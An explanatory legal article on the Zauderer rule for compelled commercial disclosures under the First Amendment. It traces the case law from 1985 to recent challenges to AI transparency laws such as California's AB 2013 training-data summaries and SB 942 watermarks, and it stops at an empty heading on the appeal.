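# The Zauderer rule on compelled commercial disclosures and AI transparency laws

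## The 1985 decision and its extension beyond misleading advertising, 1985–2014

The *Zauderer* rule is a doctrine of United States constitutional law about when a government may make a company publish facts about its product. Such laws are common. Clothes must carry their fiber content, packaged food must list its ingredients, cigarette packs must carry health warnings, and since January 2026 California has required AI developers to post summaries of their training data. These laws make businesses say things they might prefer to leave out, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also gives people and companies some protection against having to speak. The rule takes its name from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisements.

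Compelled speech is anything the government requires a person or company to say. The classic cases have little to do with commerce. In 1943 the Court held that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag, and in 1974 it struck down a law giving political candidates space to reply to newspapers that had attacked them. Commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes or informs a commercial transaction, gets less protection, and judges still disagree about where the category ends. Before 1976 purely commercial advertising had no constitutional protection. The Court extended some that year, mainly because advertising gives consumers useful information, and it relied heavily on that reason in 1985.

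*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of scrutiny that courts apply to these laws. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding. It requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and laws rarely survive it. Intermediate scrutiny comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. Under this standard, a law restricting truthful commercial speech about lawful activity must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* review is the most lenient, and most disclosure laws reviewed under it survive.

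Suppose a state makes sellers print the percentage of wool on every sweater. Under strict scrutiny, the state would struggle to show that fiber content is a compelling interest, and the seller could answer that the state could test sweaters and publish the results itself, so the label would almost certainly be struck down. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has a fair chance, but it may have to produce evidence that the label helps shoppers and explain why a narrower requirement wouldn't work. Under *Zauderer*, the label would be upheld, because the judge asks only whether the percentage is factual and uncontroversial, whether printing it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and whether the burden is too heavy. Because the choice of test can decide the outcome, the parties tend to fight hardest over which one applies.

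### The advertisement and the reprimand

In late 1981, Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, ran a small ad offering to refund drunk-driving defendants' legal fees if they were convicted. The state's disciplinary office objected that this looked like a contingent fee in a criminal case, which Ohio forbade, and he withdrew the ad after two days. His second ad ran in 36 newspapers in the spring of 1982. It showed a drawing of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had left the market in 1974 amid evidence of health problems, and told women who had been injured not to assume it was too late to sue. The firm would take a share of any money it recovered, and the ad promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe "no legal fees." The ad drew well over 200 inquiries, and Zauderer filed suit for 106 women.

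The problem was the word "fees," which covers only what a lawyer charges for the work. The advertisement didn't mention that a client who lost could still owe separate costs, such as court charges, expert witnesses, and copying.

Ohio's disciplinary office conceded that the drawing was accurate and the statements about the Shield were true. It still charged him under state rules that barred illustrations in lawyers' advertisements and barred lawyers from accepting clients they had attracted with unsolicited legal advice. It also charged him over the missing line about costs. The Supreme Court of Ohio publicly reprimanded him on all of these charges.

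The U.S. Supreme Court took the reprimand apart. Five justices threw out the discipline for the drawing and the legal advice: this was truthful commercial speech, so Ohio had to meet the *Central Hudson* standard, and its worries about manipulative pictures came with no evidence. Six justices upheld the discipline for leaving out the costs. (The same six let the reprimand for the drunk-driving notice stand, on a question of fair procedure.)

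Zauderer had argued that a duty to speak deserves the same test as a ban on speaking. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, disagreed. Ohio had not stopped Zauderer from telling the public anything; it had only required "somewhat more information." Because the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for its value to consumers, White reasoned, an advertiser's interest in withholding a particular fact is "minimal."

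Ohio therefore did not have to show that no less restrictive method would work, or that its rule reached every misleading advertisement. It also did not need a survey to prove that readers confuse fees with costs, because the risk was obvious.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought White had exaggerated the difference between compelling speech and suppressing it. Brennan would have required the state to prove that a disclosure directly served a substantial interest. He accepted that Ohio could require a line about costs, but parts of the Ohio ruling seemed to demand the full terms of the fee arrangement. Zauderer's contract ran to several pages, and printing it in full would have taken more room than the advertisement. Brennan thought that requirement plainly too burdensome.

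### The parts of the test

Later judges assembled a checklist that White never laid out, drawing on about a page of his opinion. The phrase they now argue over most, "purely factual and uncontroversial," is used there to describe what Ohio had required and is not in the sentence that begins "we hold." That helps explain why courts have had so much trouble defining it.

First, the speech must be commercial. The 1985 case clearly met this condition because it involved "advertising pure and simple," but White admitted that the boundaries of commercial speech were open to doubt. A report that a company writes only because a statute requires it is harder to classify than a newspaper advertisement.

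The required statement must also be purely factual, as a statement about a client's liability for costs is. A true statement can still cause difficulty if it is so selective that it misleads, a possibility that later judges noticed but mostly didn't pursue. The meaning of "uncontroversial" is less clear. It could mean that nobody disputes the fact's accuracy, or that the subject itself doesn't divide people. White didn't need to choose between these meanings, and the word received relatively little attention until *NIFLA v. Becerra* in 2018.

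The disclosure must also be "reasonably related" to the state's purpose. This standard is looser than *Central Hudson*'s "directly advance," and the government usually does not have to prove that people will read the notice or act on it. Finally, the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. White worried that a heavy enough duty would discourage a business from advertising at all. In 1994, for example, the Court considered a Florida disclaimer requirement so detailed that an accountant could not practically put the word "specialist" on a business card.

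### Whether the rule stops at deception

Justice White held that a disclosure rule is constitutional if it is "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers." Most product labels have some other purpose. A calorie count, for example, doesn't correct a false claim by the restaurant. If the test covers only disclosures meant to prevent deception, many familiar labels need a different defense.

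A 2005 bankruptcy statute required certain advertisers to include the words "We are a debt relief agency" and say that they helped people file for bankruptcy, or to use a substantially similar statement. A Minnesota law firm sued before anyone had enforced the statute against it, asking for *Central Hudson* scrutiny and pointing out that the government had no evidence that the firm's own advertisements misled anyone. In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz, P. A. v. United States* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Zauderer* and upheld the requirement as applied to the firm. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that promising debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy was misleading on its face, and that Congress had collected examples of such advertisements. The decision did not settle whether *Zauderer* extended beyond misleading advertising.

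The government had asserted only an interest in preventing deception, so the Court did not decide whether another interest would suffice. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that compelling commercial speech is less serious than restricting it, and said he would reconsider *Zauderer* in a suitable case. He also noted that Ohio had never dictated the exact words of its disclosure. In his view, the government could not justify a scripted disclaimer merely by asserting that it was meant to prevent deception.

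By then the federal appeals courts were dividing over whether the rule covered disclosures meant to do something other than prevent deception. The First and Second Circuits had applied it to such disclosures. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal regulations, refused to apply *Zauderer* to graphic warnings on cigarette packs because the government had not shown that the packs would otherwise mislead buyers.

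That court reversed itself two years later in a case about meat labels, *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). A 2013 federal rule required labels to state where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and ended an allowance that had simplified labeling for packers who processed animals from several countries on the same day. Trade associations asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order blocking the rule while the case continued. They lost before the trial judge and a three-judge panel, and the full court then took up the scope of *Zauderer*. Nine of eleven judges sided with the government. The majority held that *Zauderer* extends beyond deception and overruled the court's earlier decisions insofar as they had said otherwise. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, but the holding on *Zauderer*'s scope binds later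 panels of the D.C. Circuit, though not other circuits.

Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, conceded that White had stated his holding only in terms of deception, but wrote that White's reasoning applied more broadly. He reasoned that if a seller has little interest in withholding a fact, that interest remains small when the government requires disclosure for a purpose other than preventing deception.

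Williams still had to identify a sufficient government interest, and the trade associations said there was only "idle curiosity." He pointed to federal origin labels going back to 1890, to evidence that shoppers wanted the information, and to its usefulness when contaminated food comes from a known country. Some of this evidence was weak. For example, 71 to 73 percent of consumers in one survey said they would pay for origin information, but the department itself had warned that people overstate their willingness to pay when they don't actually have to. Williams relied most on the history. He concluded that these considerations together made the interest substantial, so he left open whether a lesser one would suffice.

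The majority then required little proof from the government. When the aim is to tell buyers a fact about a product, a label stating that fact obviously serves the aim, so the government needs no study to show it. The fact must still concern the product on sale.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, voted to uphold the labels but would not accept informing consumers as a sufficient purpose in itself, since every disclosure law does that. He did not think a mandate could be justified just because some buyers might want to know whether a doctor has performed abortions or which party a shop's owner supports. He relied instead on the long federal practice of favoring American farmers over foreign competitors. The court widened the rule without agreeing on how lenient it was. Kavanaugh read *Zauderer* as an application of *Central Hudson*, with demanding conditions of its own, while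 Judge Judith Rogers read it as a separate and easier standard.

### Listeners and speakers

Rogers drew on an older academic argument. In *The Constitutional Status of Commercial Speech*, Post (2000) distinguishes commercial speech from public discourse, in which people take part in forming public opinion. Post argues that the speaker's freedom to choose the message matters for its own sake in public discourse, whereas the Constitution protects commercial speech for the information it carries to an audience. On that view, a ban on truthful advertising deprives listeners of information, while a factual disclosure gives them more. The idea that free speech belongs to listeners as well as speakers is older still. *Compelled Commercial Speech and the First Amendment* (Redish, 2019) traces it to the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn.

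Post's account fits White's reasoning closely, since both start from the consumer. Its weakness, which Kavanaugh raised, is that listeners can want to know almost anything. Adler (2016), in *Compelled Commercial Speech and the Consumer "Right to Know"*, denies that a consumer's "right to know" is enough to justify compulsion and argues that markets, with limited and targeted intervention, are better at supplying what buyers want. Adler expects most existing disclosure rules to survive under that approach, though probably not labels for genetically modified food.

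According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*, the Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Business Roundtable argued in the meat case that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures meant to prevent deception. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2024), filed in a later dispute over social media reports, likewise limits the rule to factual additions to "otherwise misleading commercial advertisements."

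The fullest judicial case for this reading is the dissent of D.C. Circuit Judge Janice Rogers Brown. Brown reasoned that because a state may ban a misleading advertisement outright, it may take the milder step of requiring a correction. If the advertisement is not misleading, the state has no power to ban it, so a required disclosure cannot be justified as a milder alternative to a ban. Brown also stressed that Zauderer had chosen to advertise, so Ohio was telling him what to add rather than forcing a silent business to speak. She further noted that the Supreme Court had mentioned deception whenever it discussed disclosures of this kind.

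That last point is accurate but proves less than Brown wanted. In both cases where the Court had upheld a disclosure under the rule, the government was defending an interest in preventing deception, so the Court never had to reject a broader one. Her point about advertisers who have already spoken is harder to answer, because many modern disclosure laws apply whether or not a company advertises. Williams replied, in effect, that White's account of the seller's interest doesn't depend on whether the seller has already spoken. The holding's wording favors the narrow reading but its reasons favor the broad one, so a lower court can reasonably follow either until the Supreme Court chooses.

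Most courts have followed *Zauderer*'s reasoning and applied it beyond misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2019 in *CTIA v. Berkeley*, and as of June 2026 Sokhansanj and Arnold still counted the deception-only reading as a minority position. But that reading persists. In March 2026 the trial judge in *xAI v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's training-data law, pointed to the Supreme Court's limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and applied *Central Hudson* instead.

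## How NIFLA v. Becerra narrowed the rule, 2018–2024

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two California notices without resolving the deception question. Companies have based many of their newer arguments against disclosure laws on that decision.

### Two notices for pregnancy centers

California's law, passed in 2015, covered crisis pregnancy centers, which offer pregnancy tests and counseling and try to persuade women not to have abortions. Centers with a state medical license had to tell clients that California ran programs providing free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a phone number. Centers without a license had to say so. The centers asked for a preliminary injunction and lost in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, finding that the centers would probably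 win their challenges to both notices.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the rule did not cover the licensed centers' notice. Philip Zauderer had to explain the terms of his own services, but these centers had to publicize services offered by the state, including abortion, which Thomas called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." He gave both reasons in one passage and didn't say whether either would have been enough alone. *Zauderer* still covers nearly any fact about a company's own product if the rule didn't apply only because the services weren't the centers' own. But if a sufficiently divisive subject is enough to make the rule inapplicable, even a fact about the company's own product can fall outside it.

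Thomas then found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so he did not have to choose between that test and strict scrutiny. California wanted low-income women to know about its programs, but its law left out most of the community clinics that served them. Thomas called the law "wildly underinclusive," according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*. The state could also have advertised the programs itself.

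The unlicensed centers' notice did concern their own services, but Thomas did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied because the notice failed even that test. California had no evidence that women were mistaking these centers for medical clinics, so the harm was "purely hypothetical." The burden was also heavy. According to the Cato Institute's *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the notice had to appear on site and in all advertising, in English and any other language state law specified, and its type in advertisements had to be at least as large as the surrounding text. Thomas gave the example of a center's billboard reading "Choose Life," which would have to surround those two words with a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

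After *NIFLA*, a government may still be able to justify a disclosure requirement without proof if the risk is as obvious as the one Justice White accepted in 1985. But a government that asserts a less obvious harm now has good reason to collect evidence before it passes a law.

Thomas tried to limit the decision's effect on existing laws. He wrote that the Court did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, feared that the majority's approach would still expose ordinary consumer and securities rules to serious constitutional challenge, because virtually every disclosure law makes someone deliver a particular message. His examples included laws that make hospitals tell parents about child seat belts and petting zoos tell visitors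 to wash their hands. He correctly predicted that this passage would invite litigation, because Thomas had not explained why it did not protect California's notices, which partly served health. The word "long" gives little help to a government that wants to warn people about something new.

### What makes a fact controversial

Berkeley, California, made phone shops tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. In 2017, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to block the ordinance. After *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered, and in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) the panel again refused to block the ordinance, by two votes to one.

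Judge William Fletcher read *NIFLA* narrowly, reasoning that a factual statement does not become controversial just because someone can connect it to a controversial issue. He thought the problem in *NIFLA* was that the clinics had to deliver a message fundamentally at odds with their mission. In his view, Berkeley's notice did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy" (quoted in Courthouse News), and it summarized safety information that federal rules already required in phone manuals. Judge Michelle Friedland thought Fletcher had assessed the sentences individually and missed their combined meaning. She read the whole notice as telling customers that carrying a phone was unsafe, which she considered untrue or at least misleading, and she thought too many warnings about slight risks would teach people to ignore warnings. The decision only affirmed the denial of a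 preliminary injunction. The trade association asked the Supreme Court whether a disclosure could qualify if it was accurate but controversial, and the Court declined the case in December 2019 (SCOTUSblog, *CTIA*, 2019).

Four years later the Ninth Circuit also applied "uncontroversial" to scientific disputes. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans," which automatically put it on the list under state law. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and regulators in several other countries disagreed with the classification. Farm groups and Monsanto sued.

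California rewrote the warning several times to save it. The last version described the international agency's finding, reported that the EPA and others had reached the opposite conclusion, and referred readers to a website. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2023), two of three judges rejected it. They found it misleading because it mentioned a person's "risk," while the agency had identified only a hazard, meaning that glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure. The agency had not estimated how likely that was at the levels people encounter. The judges also found the warning controversial because it elevated "one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate." They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the warning failed. Because this was a final judgment with a permanent injunction, it carries more weight than the many preliminary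 rulings in this area.

Judge Mary Schroeder's dissent raises a serious difficulty, which is that every warning about a product's dangers conflicts with its maker's mission of selling more of it. Companies have also paid for research to create doubt about hazards before. The majority answered that the growers' objection counted because most authorities agreed with them, and that nobody had manufactured this dispute. That is a fair answer for glyphosate, but it works less well for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, whose warning the Ninth Circuit had blocked at the preliminary stage in 2022. The EPA, the international agency and the U.S. National Toxicology Program had all classified acrylamide as some level of carcinogen, but the court considered the warning controversial because two major cancer organizations and an epidemiologist disagreed. A state can therefore lose the benefit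 of *Zauderer* even when several leading scientific bodies agree with it.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gave the clearest definition in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (Fifth Circuit, 2024). The FDA had written eleven cigarette warnings, each pairing a sentence about a disease with a realistic color picture. A trial judge in Texas struck them down, reasoning that viewers could interpret the pictures differently.

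Judge Jerry Smith reversed. He read "factual" to mean that people can test the statement, as opposed to an opinion, and considered its truth under "uncontroversial." A factual statement fails that second requirement if its truth is unsettled or "overwhelmingly disproven," or if "the inherent nature of the subject raises a live, contentious political dispute." The companies never seriously disputed that smoking causes the listed conditions, but they objected that the pictures were emotional and ideological. Smith thought that a statement could upset people and still be factual, and that any reasonable viewer would read each picture together with its caption. The court upheld the warnings under the First Amendment and returned the companies' remaining federal statutory claims to the trial judge.

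The Fifth and Ninth Circuits would both probably call the glyphosate warning controversial, because its truth is unsettled. They differ over how much the speaker's own objection matters. The Fifth Circuit gives no weight to a company's dislike of a message, reasoning that Zauderer himself would otherwise have won. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the message conflicts with the company's mission, though the majority in the glyphosate case said that a conflict with business interests was not enough. The two approaches may therefore produce similar results in scientific disputes. Political disputes are harder because the Fifth Circuit distinguishes subjects that are inherently political disputes from those merely connected to one, but illustrates the distinction only with examples. It places abortion notices in the first category and social media companies' disclosures about content moderation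 in the second.

### How large a warning can be

A compelled warning can be unlawful because of its size, even if it is true and undisputed. San Francisco required advertisements for sugary drinks to carry a health warning covering at least 20 percent of their area. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (Ninth Circuit, 2019), an enlarged panel of eleven unanimously ruled against the city, but the judges split four ways on the reasons, according to *Speak for Yourself* (2019), an account of the case by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

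The majority applied *Zauderer* and decided the case on the warning's size. The city's own expert evidence indicated that a warning half as large would serve its purpose, so the city had not justified the extra space. The majority therefore didn't need to decide whether the statement about sugar was factual and uncontroversial. It also refused to set a numerical limit, so a warning covering 10 percent is not automatically valid, nor is a larger one automatically invalid. The case was an appeal from the trial court's refusal of a preliminary injunction, which that court now had to reconsider.

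The cigarette warnings fill at least 20 percent of each advertisement, the same share that San Francisco had required, and also the top half of the front and back of each pack. The Fifth Circuit weighed burden against benefit and noted that companies would keep the other 80 percent of their advertisements. R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and argued that other appeals courts had rejected far smaller warnings.

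The results are hard to reconcile, but the evidence differed. San Francisco's evidence supported a smaller warning. The FDA had studies showing that people overlooked the existing text, which typically covered about 5 percent of a pack's surface, and Congress itself had chosen the larger size. A government can defend a warning's size much more easily if it has tested several sizes first.

### Reports that are not commercial speech

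Disputes about accuracy and size matter only if *Zauderer* applies, and it applies only to commercial speech. Twice in three weeks in the summer of 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that reports California demanded from internet companies were probably not commercial speech, and it applied strict scrutiny to both requirements. In close cases the court considers three factors from a 1983 Supreme Court decision: whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The court found that one set of reports appeared to meet none of these factors and that the other failed at least two.

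*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) concerned a children's privacy law. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on the risks the service posed to them and make a timed plan to reduce those risks. The report had to address whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued.

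California argued that the reports concerned how companies handled data, and that a company could assess children's exposure to harmful material without giving an opinion on what was harmful. The judges thought a company could not do this. In the state's own example, a student researches eating disorders for school and the service then shows the student more material on the subject. The company can't judge the risk without deciding which of that material would do harm. The required reports therefore contained opinions on disputed questions, and the mitigation plans pushed companies to censor other people's speech. Confidentiality did not exempt the reports from First Amendment review, which can apply even when only the government will read what a company has to write.

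The court affirmed the preliminary injunction against the reports but sent most of the other challenged provisions back for more analysis. It limited its reasoning by contrasting the reports with a California rule requiring companies to count consumers' privacy requests, and by remarking that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" created by a service "might not create a problem." That remark, though not a holding, bears on laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

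The other law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each company had to state whether its terms of service defined six categories, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and provide any definitions. It also had to describe its policies for each category and supply detailed figures on the posts it had flagged. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial judge refused it under *Zauderer*, reasoning that the law only required companies to identify their existing policies.

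In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024), a unanimous panel reversed as to the category reports. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the reports made a company describe its practices in the state's terms and reveal its views on politically controversial topics. California called the law a transparency measure, and he replied that the question was "transparency into what?" He also wrote that it was not enough that users might find the information helpful when choosing a platform. They might equally want to know the political affiliations of its managers, but a law compelling that disclosure would surely not get lenient review.

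Smith acknowledged that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies "may be commercial speech," but described the platform's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them as "different in character and kind." The panel did not decide whether California could require companies to submit their current terms and explain, without mentioning particular categories, how they enforce them.

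The distinction is hard to apply. AB 587 required companies to report their definition of hate speech if they had one, but not to adopt one. If a platform's published definition may be commercial speech, it isn't obvious why the same words stop being commercial when the company copies them into a state form. Smith's best answer is that California chose the headings, so a company that had never defined "extremism" had to say so and would face criticism for it. That argument is weaker for a law that requires a company to hand over an existing document unchanged.

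In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Goldman (2024) thought the panel had departed from the Supreme Court's direction. Goldman, a law professor who considers *Zauderer* review too weak, saw growing signs that the Justices would treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial.

### The Supreme Court's 2024 decision

Two months before the *X Corp.* ruling, the Supreme Court mentioned *Zauderer* in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content and required them to explain individual decisions, such as removing a post, to affected users. Applying *Zauderer*, the Eleventh Circuit had blocked Florida's explanation requirement because platforms make "millions of [decisions] per day." The Fifth Circuit had found no undue burden in the Texas version because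 platforms would only have to expand a process they already used.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion vacated both judgments because neither court had considered the full range of services and activities the laws covered. Citing *Zauderer*, she told the lower courts to ask whether the explanation requirements unduly burden expression. She did not decide whether either requirement passed, or explain why a platform's account of its moderation decisions would be commercial speech or when it would be factual and uncontroversial. The two states' more general disclosure rules, such as a duty to publish moderation standards, were not before the Court.

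Commentators have treated the citation as significant. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, read the opinion as giving legislatures leeway to require factual disclosures. In *NetChoice explained*, Protect Democracy called the question whether *Zauderer* governs platform disclosures "likely resolved." The Washington Legal Foundation, which had urged the Court not to apply the rule, expressed disappointment for much the same reason in *Moody v. NetChoice; NetChoice v. Paxton* (2024).

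Kagan's citation of *Zauderer* in *Moody* suggests that she saw it as the natural starting point, but the Court assumed the rule applied without arguing for it, so "likely resolved" goes too far. The Ninth Circuit did not treat the citation as binding. In *X Corp.*, it relied on *Moody* for how to judge a challenge to an entire law, then held that the category reports fell outside *Zauderer*. The panel distinguished the earlier Florida and Texas rulings because those states had not required platforms to give their positions on named, contentious categories of speech. It acknowledged that the rulings might still be relevant to the parts of AB 587 that covered only how a company enforced its rules.

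## The first AI cases: content labels, pricing notices and training data, 2024–2026

In the first disputes over AI disclosures, California lost a case about a political parody and New York won one about pricing notices.

### A parody video and a price tag

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of her voice mocked her. Two months later California enacted AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive, digitally altered election content spread with malice near an election. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The label's text had to be at least as large as any other text in the video and stay on screen throughout.

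In *Kohls v. Bonta* (Eastern District of California, 2024), Judge John Mendez granted a preliminary injunction against almost all of the law. He found that a label of the required size would fill the entire screen in Kohls's video and many others, obscuring the joke. A smaller label would have reduced that burden but still made a satirist explain the joke. More fundamentally, California could not rely on the lenient *Zauderer* test because political parody isn't commercial speech. Mendez left in force only the requirement for spoken labels on audio recordings.

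In August 2025, Judge Mendez ruled for Kohls without a trial and struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit in the combined litigation over AB 2839 and a companion law about large platforms. The *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* lists Kohls among the parties opposing the state, so Mendez's ruling may not be final.

New York's law required businesses that used an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to print beside it, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, objected that the notice made ordinary practices such as loyalty discounts sound sinister. In *National Retail Federation v. James* (Southern District of New York, 2025), Judge Jed Rakoff applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the suit. He reasoned that the notice was true of every price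 that had to carry it, and that its truth was not in dispute just because shoppers might dislike the practice. A store could also add that the algorithm had given the customer a discount. The dismissal goes further than a refusal to block the law temporarily, but other courts don't have to follow it.

In the price notice, a seller described its own offer to the person deciding whether to accept it. Kohls was not selling anything to his viewers, and the label would have changed a political work. These differences, rather than the technology, explain the different outcomes. A rule requiring a company to label its own AI-generated product photographs would resemble the New York case, while a rule requiring a novelist to label an AI-assisted chapter would resemble *Kohls*, even if both labels had the same wording.

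### Marks inside AI-generated files

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers companies whose systems generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden mark in each file identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, and provide a free tool for detecting such marks. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

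Making the visible label optional avoids most of the problem in *Kohls* because a satirist can leave it off. The hidden mark takes up no space on the screen, and the information it records, where the file came from, is plainly factual. An artist might still object to having a company's mark in a finished work, especially if the mark is designed to be hard to remove.

The law is more vulnerable on whether the mark is commercial speech. People who check a suspicious picture usually aren't shopping for an image generator. If a court decides that a disclosure must help a customer with a purchase, even an accurate mark may not qualify for *Zauderer*. The 2027 duties will also require platforms to show information about pictures that other people made and posted. A requirement to report what a file contains is easier to defend than one to judge whether a picture is deceptive.

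### What AB 2013 asks for

*xAI v. Bonta* directly raises the question of commercial speech. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts some security, aviation and defense systems.

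The summary must address twelve topics. Most are factual, such as who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Two concern purpose, requiring developers to describe how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system and why they cleaned or modified the data.

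AB2013 does not specify how detailed a training data summary must be and has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries by then. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. It would be of very little help to someone trying to find out whether OpenAI had used a particular drawing.

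xAI (now SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued in the Central District of California on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs and that only its competitors would benefit from technical details about the data. It had nevertheless published its own short summary, dated the day after it sued.

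### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He first had to decide whether the summaries it requires were commercial speech, because otherwise strict scrutiny would apply. Although the summaries are not advertisements and don't propose a sale, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about Oregon's drug-price reports, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, had treated required information as commercial if it informed people about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal thought AB 2013 did "precisely" that, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. For example, someone choosing a model for medical questions might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

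xAI said that California's real aim was to influence what its models say. It pointed to a passage in the legislative record about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal answered that the phrase came from a labor federation supporting the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated a model's answers. He accepted that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

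The legislative record gives xAI somewhat more support than that answer suggests. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California on appeal, quotes a state Senate analysis saying that transparency about training data would help "identify and mitigate biases." The group replies that bias is often a technical fault, as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes makes bad predictions for weekends. Finding such faults is a good reason for disclosure. xAI's case would be much stronger if the statute required companies to say whether their models are biased, but it doesn't.

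Bernal then had to choose between the two more lenient tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would probably have been enough to uphold the law under *Zauderer*. But he chose *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court had made only "limited use" of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 was even further from the facts of that 1985 case.

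This is the least persuasive part of the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind trial judges in California, had held in the Berkeley phone case that *Zauderer* extends beyond deception. Bernal also relied on a remark in *Milavetz* that the Supreme Court had applied *Central Hudson* in an earlier case to advertising that wasn't inherently misleading. The earlier case was about limits on what lawyers could advertise, so it doesn't show which test applies when the government requires more information.

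Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal doubted that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries did little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the state had required too much disclosure. Consumer curiosity alone would not usually justify such a law, though California might still prove that it had other aims.

Bernal concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but that the evidence was too thin to show the likelihood of success that a preliminary injunction requires. In free speech cases, however, the government usually has to justify its law even at this early stage, so xAI can argue that gaps in the evidence should have counted against California. He also found that xAI was unlikely to win its vagueness claim on the existing record.

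### The arguments on appeal

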